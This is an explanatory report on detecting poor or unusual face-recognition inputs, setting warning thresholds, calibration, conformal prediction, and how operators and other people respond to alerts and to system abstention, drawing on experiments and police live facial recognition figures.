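The four general scores are almost equally mediocre at detecting blur and similar damage. Maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 71 per cent on these inputs, which is poor on either definition. Slight changes, including small differences in how someone takes the picture, are even harder to detect. A new camera could easily cause such changes, so an agency can't rely on these scores to detect that a camera has been replaced.

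S-PUNA, the method proposed in the same paper, does far better because it learns from a set of normal images and an unsorted set that includes altered ones. But this advantage depends on having trained on the right kind of change. Its AUROC on noise, blur and compression fell from 99.7 to between 68 and 73 when it was trained on one of the other three changes instead. An agency that installs a new camera could train a detector on a few thousand of the camera's pictures, but should not expect it to catch a different problem later.

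One reason for the weak results is that a network learns to ignore differences that don't help its task. In the same experiments, the network's middle layers separated altered from normal images better than its last layers did. Face recognition developers want a person to have the same template in sunlight and in shade, so the template may contain little trace of the lighting. This favors inspecting the picture or the middle layers, as FROQ does, although the results for objects do not prove that the pattern holds for faces.

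Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 54, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In another experiment, they trained a detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that real detectors lack. It still could not fully separate the harder sets, so part of the error came from the features themselves, and a better formula for scoring those features could not remove it.

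### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

An input can be unusual without causing an error. For example, face-matching software at a passport gate may correctly match a traveller under green emergency lighting that the developers never tested, in which case a warning would only cause delay. An ordinary image can also lead to an error. If a sharp, evenly lit portrait shows a stranger who looks like someone in the gallery, the top candidate will be wrong.

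In tests on objects, some changes to an image cause errors and others do not. Zhu, Chen and colleagues point out that networks can reliably handle a little added noise, so a detector has no reason to reject those images. *TASTE* (2026) notes that rotating a picture can cause many errors while barely changing its overall statistics.

The ranking of detectors can reverse depending on what they are meant to detect. Zhu, Chen and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a newer method, on one network and four sets of unfamiliar images. GradNorm's FPR95 was about 28 percentage points lower (better) when every ordinary test image counted as normal, including misclassified ones. When only correctly classified images counted as normal, the older method's FPR95 was about 17 points lower. Across 45 networks, no newer method consistently beat maximum softmax probability by much.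 For a warning meant to prevent mistakes, the comparison that counts only correctly classified images as normal is more relevant.

Some benchmarks go further and count altered pictures of familiar objects as normal, even if they are blurred or drawn. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes this "full-spectrum" approach, which penalizes a detector for flagging the same changes that earn it credit in the previous table. On such a test, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 59.4 for energy and 80.1 for the best version of its own method. That version processes only about one image per second. A faster version processes 85, but its AUROC is 68.3. A buyer can learn little from a vendor's headline figure without knowing whether the test counted blurred pictures as normal.

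Detecting unusual conditions is still useful for maintenance. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) aims to recognise abnormal operating conditions, not to predict whether each answer is correct. Such a detector could alert a technician to a fogged lens, and it is also a sensible precaution for a new kind of input on which nobody has measured the error rate. But an operator deciding about one person needs a score that testers have checked against actual recognition errors, including false matches.

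### Which methods can name the defect

"Head turned too far" is more useful to an operator than "quality 31". Yang shows how component measurements could be turned into instructions while someone takes a passport photo. For example, a head angle of 20 degrees leads to "face forward", and a mouth-openness value of 0.08 leads to "close mouth". The other methods offer less detail.

| Method | What it can tell the operator |
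|---|---|
| Component checks | Which property is poor, such as pose, lighting or covering |
| Unified score, SER-FIQ, MagFace, FROQ | The picture is probably hard to recognise, but not why |
| General out-of-distribution scores | The input is unfamiliar or the network is unsure, but not why |
| Gallery checks, such as the extreme value machine | The person may not be in the gallery |

Even a component may be less specific than an operator needs. NIST measures covering as a single proportion, which is enough for a message such as "about 40 per cent of the face is covered". To report "lower face covered", the software must also locate the covering, for example by checking the eyes and mouth separately.

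A named defect may not affect the result. An open mouth breaks the rules for passport photos, but a modern algorithm may still match the face. One reasonable design is to base the warning on a score tested against recognition errors and use the components to explain the likely reason. If no component is clearly poor, the system should report the cause as unknown, because a wrong explanation could lead the operator to fix the lighting when the problem is something else.

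The right instruction also depends on whether the person is still in front of the camera. At a gate, "remove scarf" can fix the problem in seconds. A detective with recorded footage can't ask the suspect to turn round, so when the same check fails, the system should suggest looking for another frame or camera. In the Dillon case, a message that the face was small and turned away could have given the investigator a reason to ask for footage of the man's earlier visits.

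## How often a warning should fire

A detector scores each picture by how poor or unusual it is, and someone has to choose the score that triggers a warning to the operator. A lower threshold catches more bad pictures but also interrupts operators over more good ones. Because bad pictures are usually rare, even a good detector can produce more false warnings than true ones.

### What share of warnings are right

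Let b be the share of inputs that are bad, meaning that the system can't handle them. Let d be the detection rate, the share of bad inputs that trigger a warning, and f the false alarm rate, the share of good inputs that trigger one. The share of warnings that are right, also known as *precision* or *positive predictive value*, is

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a system processes 10,000 images a day and 200 of them are bad. The table compares two warning settings.

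| | Sensitive setting | Quieter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Bad images flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Good images flagged | 490 | 98 |
| Total warnings | 670 | 218 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 27% | 55% |
| Bad images missed | 20 | 80 |
| Review time at two minutes each | about 22 hours | about 7 hours |

The sensitive setting catches 60 more bad images but takes about 15 more hours of staff time, or about 15 minutes for each extra image caught. That is worth it if a bad image could lead to an arrest, but probably not if it would only send a traveller to a staffed desk.

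Both settings assume a very good detector. A detector with an AUROC of 90 per cent has to flag about 43 per cent of good pictures to catch 95 per cent of bad ones. Here it would produce about 4,400 warnings a day, and only about 4 per cent of them would be correct.

Precision also changes with the share of bad images, even with the same detector. At the sensitive setting, 82 per cent of warnings would be right if one image in five were bad, but only 3.5 per cent if one in 500 were. Suppliers often test on sets with many bad images, so a buyer should ask for the detection and false alarm rates and use them to calculate the precision for their own site.

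### When operators ignore some of the warnings

Flagging a bad image does no good if the operator ignores the flag. Suppose operators act on half of the warnings at the sensitive setting and four-fifths at the quieter one. They would then deal with 90 bad images at the sensitive setting and 96 at the quieter one, so the quieter setting would protect slightly more people in a third of the review time.

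Those heeding rates are assumptions. The sensitive setting is better whenever its heeding rate is more than two-thirds of the quieter setting's. For example, if operators heed 80 per cent of warnings at the quieter setting, they would need to heed more than about 53 per cent at the sensitive one. An agency could estimate both rates in a pilot by recording what operators do after each warning.

### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

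The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to warnings from a system that has often given false ones. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when a warning appears, from *reliance*, carrying on as normal when none does. An operator complies by checking a flagged image and relies on the system by treating an unflagged one as sound. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed problems should reduce only reliance.

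Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested alarms of differing accuracy with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but also sounded falsely 32 times. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but caught only eight failures.

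The false alarms did more harm than the missed failures. Sensitivity, or how well people told real failures from normal readings, fell from 3.03 with no alarm to 2.61 with the alarm that missed failures and 2.04 with the one that gave false alarms.

However, the students still responded to the imperfect alarm. They agreed with 93 per cent of its true alarms, compared with 96 per cent for the perfect alarm, and also with 35 per cent of its false ones, so the loss of sensitivity came mainly from believing false alarms. About 56 per cent of the imperfect alarm's warnings were right, which is close to the quieter setting in the worked example. The experiment therefore gives little support for the idea that people will dismiss a large share of true warnings at that level. But the students earned bonuses for good performance and expected frequent failures, and each group had only seven or eight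 people.

Even when the alarm was silent, the false alarms also made people follow the target less accurately than those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge themselves. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, although that experiment had too little statistical power to settle the matter.

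These alarms made only one kind of error, which is unrealistic. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested cues that made both kinds. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. A red cue meant "threat" and a green one "no threat", and after each answer the students learned whether they had been right. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by comparing the students' readiness to report a threat (their criterion) with and without each cue.

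In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90 per cent of the time. Students relied on it when the red cue was right 95 per cent of the time, but not when the red cue was right only 75 per cent. False alarms had made them distrust the green all-clear, even though it was just as accurate in both groups. But making the green cue less accurate had no significant effect on how readily other students followed the red one.

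An operator who sees many false warnings may therefore start to double-check unflagged pictures too. In the worked example this would waste a lot of time, since more than 99 per cent of the unflagged pictures are sound at either setting. The effect may be weaker in the example than it was among the students, because half of the students' images contained a target, while bad pictures are much rarer in the example.

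### Evidence against a simple rule

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies and estimated that an aid becomes worse than no aid when its reliability falls below about 70 per cent. This figure can't serve as a minimum for precision, because reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no warning. The sensitive setting in the worked example is 95 per cent reliable by that measure, even though 73 per cent of its warnings are false.

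Other results cast doubt on the cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of alarms that were right. This suggests that people can tolerate quite a few false alarms before they stop responding.

The most relevant counterexample is a 2009 study of professionals at work, in which Wickens and other colleagues examined 495 alerts warning US air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45 per cent were false, with the share ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

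Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and judge whether an alert makes sense. A face recognition operator could similarly check a warning such as "face turned away", but not one such as "unfamiliar input". False alarms may therefore do less harm when the warning names a visible defect, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Alert counts from live face recognition

Police forces publish some of the best real-world alert counts, from live watchlist matching. These alerts signal a possible match rather than a bad image, but the same formula applies if people on the watchlist take the place of bad images.

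Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces with cameras on or near marked vehicles. According to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system generated 292 alerts, of which nine were incorrect. The force reports an error rate of 0.00065 per cent, which is the nine incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts gives 3.1 per cent.

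A passer-by had about a one in 153,000 chance of setting off a false alert, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know the chance that it is wrong, which was about one in 32. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, notes that the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the rate.

The force's commissioner said none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest, but each led to an interaction. Officers review every alert on screen before they approach anyone, so the review apparently stopped none of the nine. This isn't necessarily a failure, because under the procedure, officers also verify an alert by speaking to the person.

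London's Metropolitan Police had an even higher share of correct alerts. POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment up to 16 October but gives no totals. Its rows add up to about 2,900 alerts, including 17 confirmed as false and about 50 listed as true but unconfirmed. A few rows contain mistakes, but roughly 98 per cent of the alerts would still be right even if all the unconfirmed ones were wrong.

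Two other London operations show how much this share depends on who walks past. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert among more than 470,000 people who passed the force's fixed cameras in Croydon. That operation led to 37 arrests for breaches of court conditions alone. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that a British Transport Police trial at railway stations had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones.

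| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1.38 million | 292 | 9 | 6.5 | 97% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 3 | 99.5% |
| Croydon fixed cameras | over 470,000 | not stated | 1 | about 2 | not stated |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 3 | 0% |

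Per face, the railway system was about as accurate as the others, but it found nobody it was looking for, either because few wanted people passed the cameras or because it missed them. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the trade press later reported a similar result. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the system had scanned more than 500,000 faces by the end of September, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. These figures are interim, because British Transport Police announced an extension of the trial to November (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*).

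Official guidance in England and Wales allows far more false alerts than any of these forces reported. College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) recommends that fewer than one in 1,000 people who pass the camera set off a false alert. At a rate of one in 1,000, the Western Australian trial would have produced about 1,380 false alerts alongside its 283 correct ones, so five out of six alerts would have been wrong. A contract that copies this limit should also require a minimum share of alerts to be correct, calculated for the expected number of wanted people.

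Short trials can show only that the false alert rate is not very high. The UK Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) records tests at the port of Holyhead that scanned about 7,500 faces in total and produced no incorrect alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. If an event does not occur in n independent attempts, the upper limit for its rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n, which here is one in 2,500. The tests therefore met their target of one in 1,000, but they were too small to show whether the system matched London's rate of about one false alert in 300,000 faces.

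Small numbers also make it hard to compare groups of people. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved black people, and the force called the imbalance not statistically significant, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether it was significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of those people were black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people by chance about 5 per cent of the time. If a third were, the figure would be about 0.3 per cent. The force would need to estimate the makeup of both the crowd and the watchlist to settle the question.

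None of these counts includes wanted people who passed without an alert. To measure those misses, the College of Policing recommends adding staff to a test watchlist and having them walk past the camera. The counts also don't show how many faces were too blurred, covered or turned away to compare, so they can't be used to set a threshold for input warnings.

### When errors are rare

An officer whose alerts are right 99.5 per cent of the time sees one false alert in 200. With so few false alerts, the officer may accept one as real, which is the opposite problem to crying wolf. People often miss things they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images of cluttered objects, as baggage screeners do. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent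 when only one in 100 did.

Some researchers thought people were pressing "absent" out of habit. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. If that explanation held for face matching, an undo button would largely solve the problem.

The early evidence on faces was mixed. Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell found in 2010 that people were no more likely to miss mismatched faces when these were rare. Papesh and Goldinger found the opposite in 2014, using photographs taken an average of a year and a half apart. People were more likely to accept a mismatched pair as the same person when mismatches made up 10 per cent of the pairs than when they made up half. The effect persisted when people could correct their answers, had to state how certain they were or could look at the faces again.

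The second team may have found an effect because it used harder photographs. These are also closer to what a passport check involves, where the stored picture may be years old. Impostors at a real gate are far rarer than one in ten, so the laboratory results may understate the problem.

A well-chosen warning can help by making operators less likely to expect every image to be fine. Its precision is the share of flagged images that are bad. In the worked example, 2 per cent of all images are bad, compared with 27 per cent of those flagged at the sensitive setting and 55 per cent at the quieter one. An operator who reviews only flagged images would see a bad one several times an hour. Bad images that the detector missed would be even rarer among the unflagged images, so operators would probably be less likely to notice them.

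### Why calibration fails when the inputs change

A system could give the probability that its answer is right instead of a warning that is either on or off. The agency then needs to know how well calibrated the system is, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

Testers usually sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose a system gives 600 answers at 95 per cent confidence, of which 93 per cent are right, and 400 at 70 per cent confidence, of which 60 per cent are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points.

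Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks were often overconfident, and that a simple correction called *temperature scaling* worked well. It divides a classifier's logits by a single number, T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. A T greater than 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the ranking of the answers. Developers choose T using a sample of images with known answers.

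The correction is only as reliable as that sample. A system might mark 1,000 answers 90 per cent, 900 of them from clear pictures and 100 from blurred ones. If 94 per cent of the clear answers and 54 per cent of the blurred ones are right, the total is 900, and the system is perfectly calibrated. If the lens then gets dirty and half of the pictures are blurred, accuracy drops to 74 per cent, while the screen still shows 90. Even before the lens got dirty, the 90 badly misled any operator with a blurred picture.

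In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration on a large scale by adding increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage to images. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, and temperature scaling lost much of its advantage. Combinations of separately trained networks held up best, but their calibration also got worse.

In face recognition, calibration can fail even when the pictures stay the same, because the probability of a match also depends on how many of the people searched for are in the gallery. A developer who calibrated a system in Croydon could reasonably label a typical alert as almost certainly right. At the railway stations, the same label would have appeared on the only alert up to June, which was false. An agency should therefore recalibrate when it changes the camera, the location or the watchlist.

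### Answering fewer inputs to make fewer errors

A system can also lower its error rate by withholding answers on flagged images. Designers then have to balance the share of inputs the system answers against the error rate among those answers. Suppose the system in the worked example gives wrong answers on 30 per cent of bad images and 1 per cent of good ones, whether or not the detector flags them.

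| | Images answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10,000 | 158 | 1.6% |
| Withhold at the quieter setting | 9,782 | 121 | 1.2% |
| Withhold at the sensitive setting | 9,330 | 99 | 1.1% |

The sensitive setting withholds about three times as many answers as the quieter one for a small further gain. Of the 99 errors that remain, 93 are on good images, so catching the last 20 bad images would remove at most six. To reduce errors much further, the designer would need a score that also predicts mistakes on good images, such as those caused by a lookalike in the gallery.

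Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. On a standard set of object photographs, their method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence, while labelling almost 60 per cent of the images. An image counted as correctly labelled if the right label was among the network's top five.

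This guarantee assumes that future images come from the same mix as those used to choose the threshold. If the share of bad images in the worked example rose from 2 to 20 per cent, the system would answer only 7,800 images at the sensitive setting, and the error rate among them would rise from 1.1 to 1.7 per cent. The detector would work as before, but it would miss more bad images because there would be more of them.

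### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works with any recognition network and requires no assumption about how the network's scores are distributed.

To apply it to a face search, a developer could take 999 probes of people known to be in the gallery and measure the distance between each probe's template and the template of the right person. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the developer sorts these distances and takes the 900th smallest as the limit. In general, with n probes and an allowed failure rate α, the limit is the distance in position

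k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For each new search, the system lists everyone in the gallery whose distance from the probe is no greater than the limit.

The proof assumes that the new probe comes from the same source as the other 999. Its distance to the right person is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the first 900, in which case the right person is on the list. The technical name for this assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the order in which the 1,000 probes arrived carries no information about their distances.

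A blurred probe can break that condition because it tends to be further from the right person's template. Suppose the list leaves out the right person for 8 per cent of clear probes and 48 per cent of blurred ones. If 5 per cent of probes are blurred, the overall failure rate is 10 per cent, as the developer intended. If half are blurred, it rises to 28 per cent. As with calibration, the guarantee covers only the average, so it can hold even when the right person is missing from nearly half of the lists for blurred probes.

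The guarantee also has limits unrelated to blur. It does not cover target-absent searches, where the right person is not in the gallery and so cannot be on any list. In a gallery of ten million, a list that meets the guarantee might also contain thousands of strangers.

The same idea can set the false alarm rate of an input warning. The developer collects 999 normal pictures, gives each an unusualness score, and calculates for every new picture

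p = (1 + number of normal pictures with an equal or higher score) / 1,000

If the system warns whenever p is 0.01 or less, on average no more than 1 per cent of normal pictures will trigger a warning. The choice of threshold directly limits the rate of false warnings, but it does not guarantee how many bad inputs the system will catch.

That guarantee holds only while new pictures resemble the normal ones used to calibrate the warning. A new camera could make every picture look slightly unusual and push the false alarm rate from 1 to 20 per cent overnight. An agency should record the daily warning rate, because a sudden rise probably means that the camera or the lighting has changed. It should then collect a new set of normal pictures and check that the system still recognises faces correctly in them before recalibrating. If the system doesn't, recalibrating would silence the warnings without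 fixing the problem.

Statisticians have developed conformal methods for changing conditions. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed one that gives more weight to the calibration images that most resemble the new ones. It requires a good estimate of how the mix of images has changed, and it can't help with kinds of images absent from the calibration set. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another that makes the sets larger after each failure and smaller after successes, so the long-run failure rate stays near its target. But this method requires the right answer soon after each prediction. A passport officer can often supply it within minutes, but a detective may not learn for months, if ever, whether the right person was on the list.

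## Withholding the answer

In the worked example, the sensitive setting withholds the system's answer on 670 of 10,000 images a day. Someone still has to decide what to do about the people in those images, so the value of withholding the answer depends on how good those decisions are.

Researchers often estimate this without a trial. They combine two sets of records:

team accuracy = s × A + (1 − s) × H

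where s is the share of cases the system answers, A is its accuracy on those cases, and H is the accuracy of the people who handle the rest. They usually take H from people who worked without any system. This assumes that someone who has just read that the system is withholding its answer will decide as if the system did not exist. Experiments with wildlife photographs and hospital patients contradict that assumption, in opposite directions. The best evidence from faces can't test it directly, but it does show what happens when a label gives no verdict.

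### Faces marked "unresolved"

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) ran three experiments with 30 students each. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 195 showed the same person. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The "unresolved" label simulated a passport gate failing to match a traveller and leaving the decision to an officer.

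In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were correct, 20 per cent were wrong and 20 per cent were "unresolved". The first group was told to ignore the labels. The second group knew that some labels would be wrong and was told to check each pair carefully. The table shows the percentage of pairs the groups judged correctly.

| Instruction and type of pair | Correct label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
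|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels, same person | 81 | 76 | 72 |
| Ignore the labels, different people | 69 | 63 | 61 |
| Check carefully, same person | 85 | 74 | 66 |
| Check carefully, different people | 70 | 69 | 48 |

In the first experiment, accuracy with "unresolved" labels did not differ significantly from accuracy with correct or wrong labels. The second experiment gives better support for abstention. When the faces belonged to different people, students were right 69 per cent of the time with an "unresolved" label and 48 per cent with a label that wrongly read "same".

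No pair appeared without a label, so we can't tell whether "unresolved" made students better or worse than a blank screen would have.

The third experiment gave students more reason to trust the labels. None was wrong in the first two-thirds of the task, and for the first third the screen also showed whether each answer was right. When wrong labels appeared in the final third, students were not significantly more accurate overall with "unresolved" than with a wrong label. On unresolved pairs of different people, accuracy fell as low as 40 per cent during the experiment, though this figure is very rough because each student saw only one such pair in each third of the task. The students had probably learned that nearly every pair matched, and so assumed a match when the label was "unresolved". Passport officers, who mostly see genuine travellers, may form the same habit.

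### When withholding beats showing the answer

Withholding protects people from wrong answers and deprives them of right ones. Let q be the share of the flagged answers that are wrong. Withholding them all improves people's accuracy if

q > (R − U) / (R − W)

where R is people's accuracy when they see a right answer, W is their accuracy when they see a wrong one, and U is their accuracy when the system withholds it.

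For same-person pairs in the second experiment, the limit is (85 − 74) / (85 − 66), or about 58 per cent. The students would have done better to see the flagged answers unless more than 58 per cent of them were wrong. For different-person pairs, the limit is (70 − 69) / (70 − 48), or about 5 per cent, so withholding helps even if most flagged answers are right. These limits are very uncertain. The first experiment's figures give 56 per cent for same-person pairs and 75 per cent for different-person pairs.

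In the worked example, 59 of the 670 answers withheld at the sensitive setting (9 per cent) would have been wrong. If that share applied to both kinds of pair and officers behaved like the second group of students, withholding answers would help officers catch impostors but also make them turn away more genuine travellers. A border agency might accept that trade-off, since a wrongly rejected traveller usually loses only some time. It should measure both errors before deciding, because nearly all travellers are genuine and a small rise in wrong rejections affects many people.

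### Telling people that the system has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what a system should reveal when it defers, meaning that it leaves a decision to a person. They asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The system had deferred on all 80 photographs. Each person saw some photographs with no message, some with a notice that the system had deferred, some with its prediction, and some with both. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

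| Message beside the photograph | Photographs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| System deferred | 61.9% |
| System's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The notice alone gave the best result. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took it as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but the study did not record how long people looked. If they are right, the notice helped people do better than they would have without it.

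Showing the prediction did harm because people and the system tended to fail on the same photographs. When the prediction was right, most people already agreed with it, so seeing it raised their accuracy by only 5 points. When it was wrong, people were more often unsure, and seeing it lowered their accuracy by almost 9 points. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the system was right on half of them. A system that is usually right on the cases it flags would do less harm by showing its prediction.

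The experiment also shows why H is easy to overestimate. The participants labelled only about 60 per cent of the deferred photographs correctly, whereas individual volunteers had earlier labelled about 96 per cent of a much broader set of these photographs correctly. The two groups were different people, but the deferred photographs were also much harder. An agency that tests its officers on ordinary passport photos will therefore learn little about how well they will do on the faces its gates can't match.

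Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results will hold for other tasks or for experts. They gave the same survey to two specialists who worked with the photographs, and the deferral notice helped both, but two people are too few to show whether it helps experts in general.

### When people take a withheld answer to mean "no"

Clinicians did worse after a similar notice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

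Everyone judged three cases before hearing about any AI tool, which gives a cleaner baseline than in either earlier study. One group then saw all of the tool's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were mostly wrong. They had to confirm that the message was not an opinion about the patient before continuing.

The table covers only the conditions that the tool mostly got wrong. A treatment counts as unnecessary if the patient did not have the condition, and as missed if the patient had it but was not treated for it.

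| What clinicians saw | Decisions that were right | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Notice that the tool had deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions returned unnecessary treatments to their level without the tool, but clinicians still missed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Overall accuracy recovered only partly, to 55 per cent compared with 62 per cent without the tool, although this difference was not statistically significant.

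Greater caution about treating patients can't fully explain this, since it should have cut unnecessary treatments to below 40 per cent. Sensitivity calculated from these averages fell from about 0.75 without the tool to 0.43 with the notice, so the clinicians also seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment. The averages are imprecise, and tiredness may have contributed because the cases without the tool always came first.

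Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Although the clinicians passed the comprehension check, they may have read the notice as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Or the predictions still on screen for the other conditions may have distracted them. The second explanation could account for the difference from the wildlife study, where people never saw a prediction for one part of a case and a notice for another.

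Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work, and by 2 among those who had. Practice may help people understand what a deferral means. But the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of doctors, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

The tool in this experiment also deferred with unrealistic accuracy, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Only about 11 per cent of the withheld predictions were right, compared with 91 per cent of those withheld at the sensitive setting in the worked example. A real system would therefore withhold far more correct predictions than this one did.

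Research on breast screening also raises concern about how people read a missing answer. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 volunteers without medical training look for rare cancers in breast X-rays, using a computer aid that was right about two-thirds of the time. Some saw a message only when the aid suspected cancer. Others saw a message on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when it did not. The second group missed more cancers overall, and the aid's failure to flag a cancer affected them more.

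An explicit all-clear may therefore be more dangerous than no message, but showing no message isn't safe either. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed many cancers when the aid gave no cue. Neither study tested a message saying that the aid could not judge the image, and neither is about faces. Still, a face search that withholds its answer and shows "no match" would give a false all-clear.

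### The mix of cases left for people

Abstention also changes which cases people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed 226 people 150 pictures of galaxies that a system had deferred, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. People correctly identified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when half of the pictures showed one, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten did. Accuracy on the other type of galaxy also fell when that type was the common one.

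Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a more even mix of answers and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one, as students do when five exam answers in a row are B. In both uneven groups, the longer someone had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched.

Nearly all the travellers whom passport gates refer to officers are genuine. If officers react as these volunteers did, they will start rejecting some genuine travellers after a long run of acceptances. In Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, however, students became too ready to accept, possibly because they had learned from early feedback that most pairs matched. The people judging galaxies had no feedback. An agency could tell officers roughly what share of referred travellers are genuine, which may stop them expecting an even mix. This might also make them less watchful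 for the rare impostor, so the agency should test how it affects both kinds of error.

A system can withhold answers more often for some groups than for others, which can be unfair. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods of deferral on chest X-rays, using a system trained on images of which only 3 per cent belonged to the rarer class. When the methods withheld about a tenth of all answers, they withheld between 38 and 48 per cent of those for the rarer class. Face recognition could have a similar problem with groups that are rare in its training data. Some quality checks also give lower brightness scores to people with darker skin. An agency should therefore record how often its system withholds an answer for each group, because repeatedly sending the same people for manual checks burdens them.

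### How abstention affects later advice

People who have seen a system abstain may treat its next answer differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions and an AI adviser. The adviser answered every time for one group, but showed the other group "No advice available." on two of the first six decisions. The researchers told this second group that the adviser would offer advice when it was likely to help, but they had chosen the two decisions at random.

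On the last two decisions, both groups received good advice. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53 per cent of those who had seen abstentions switched to the recommended option, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68 per cent with abstentions and 73 per cent without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

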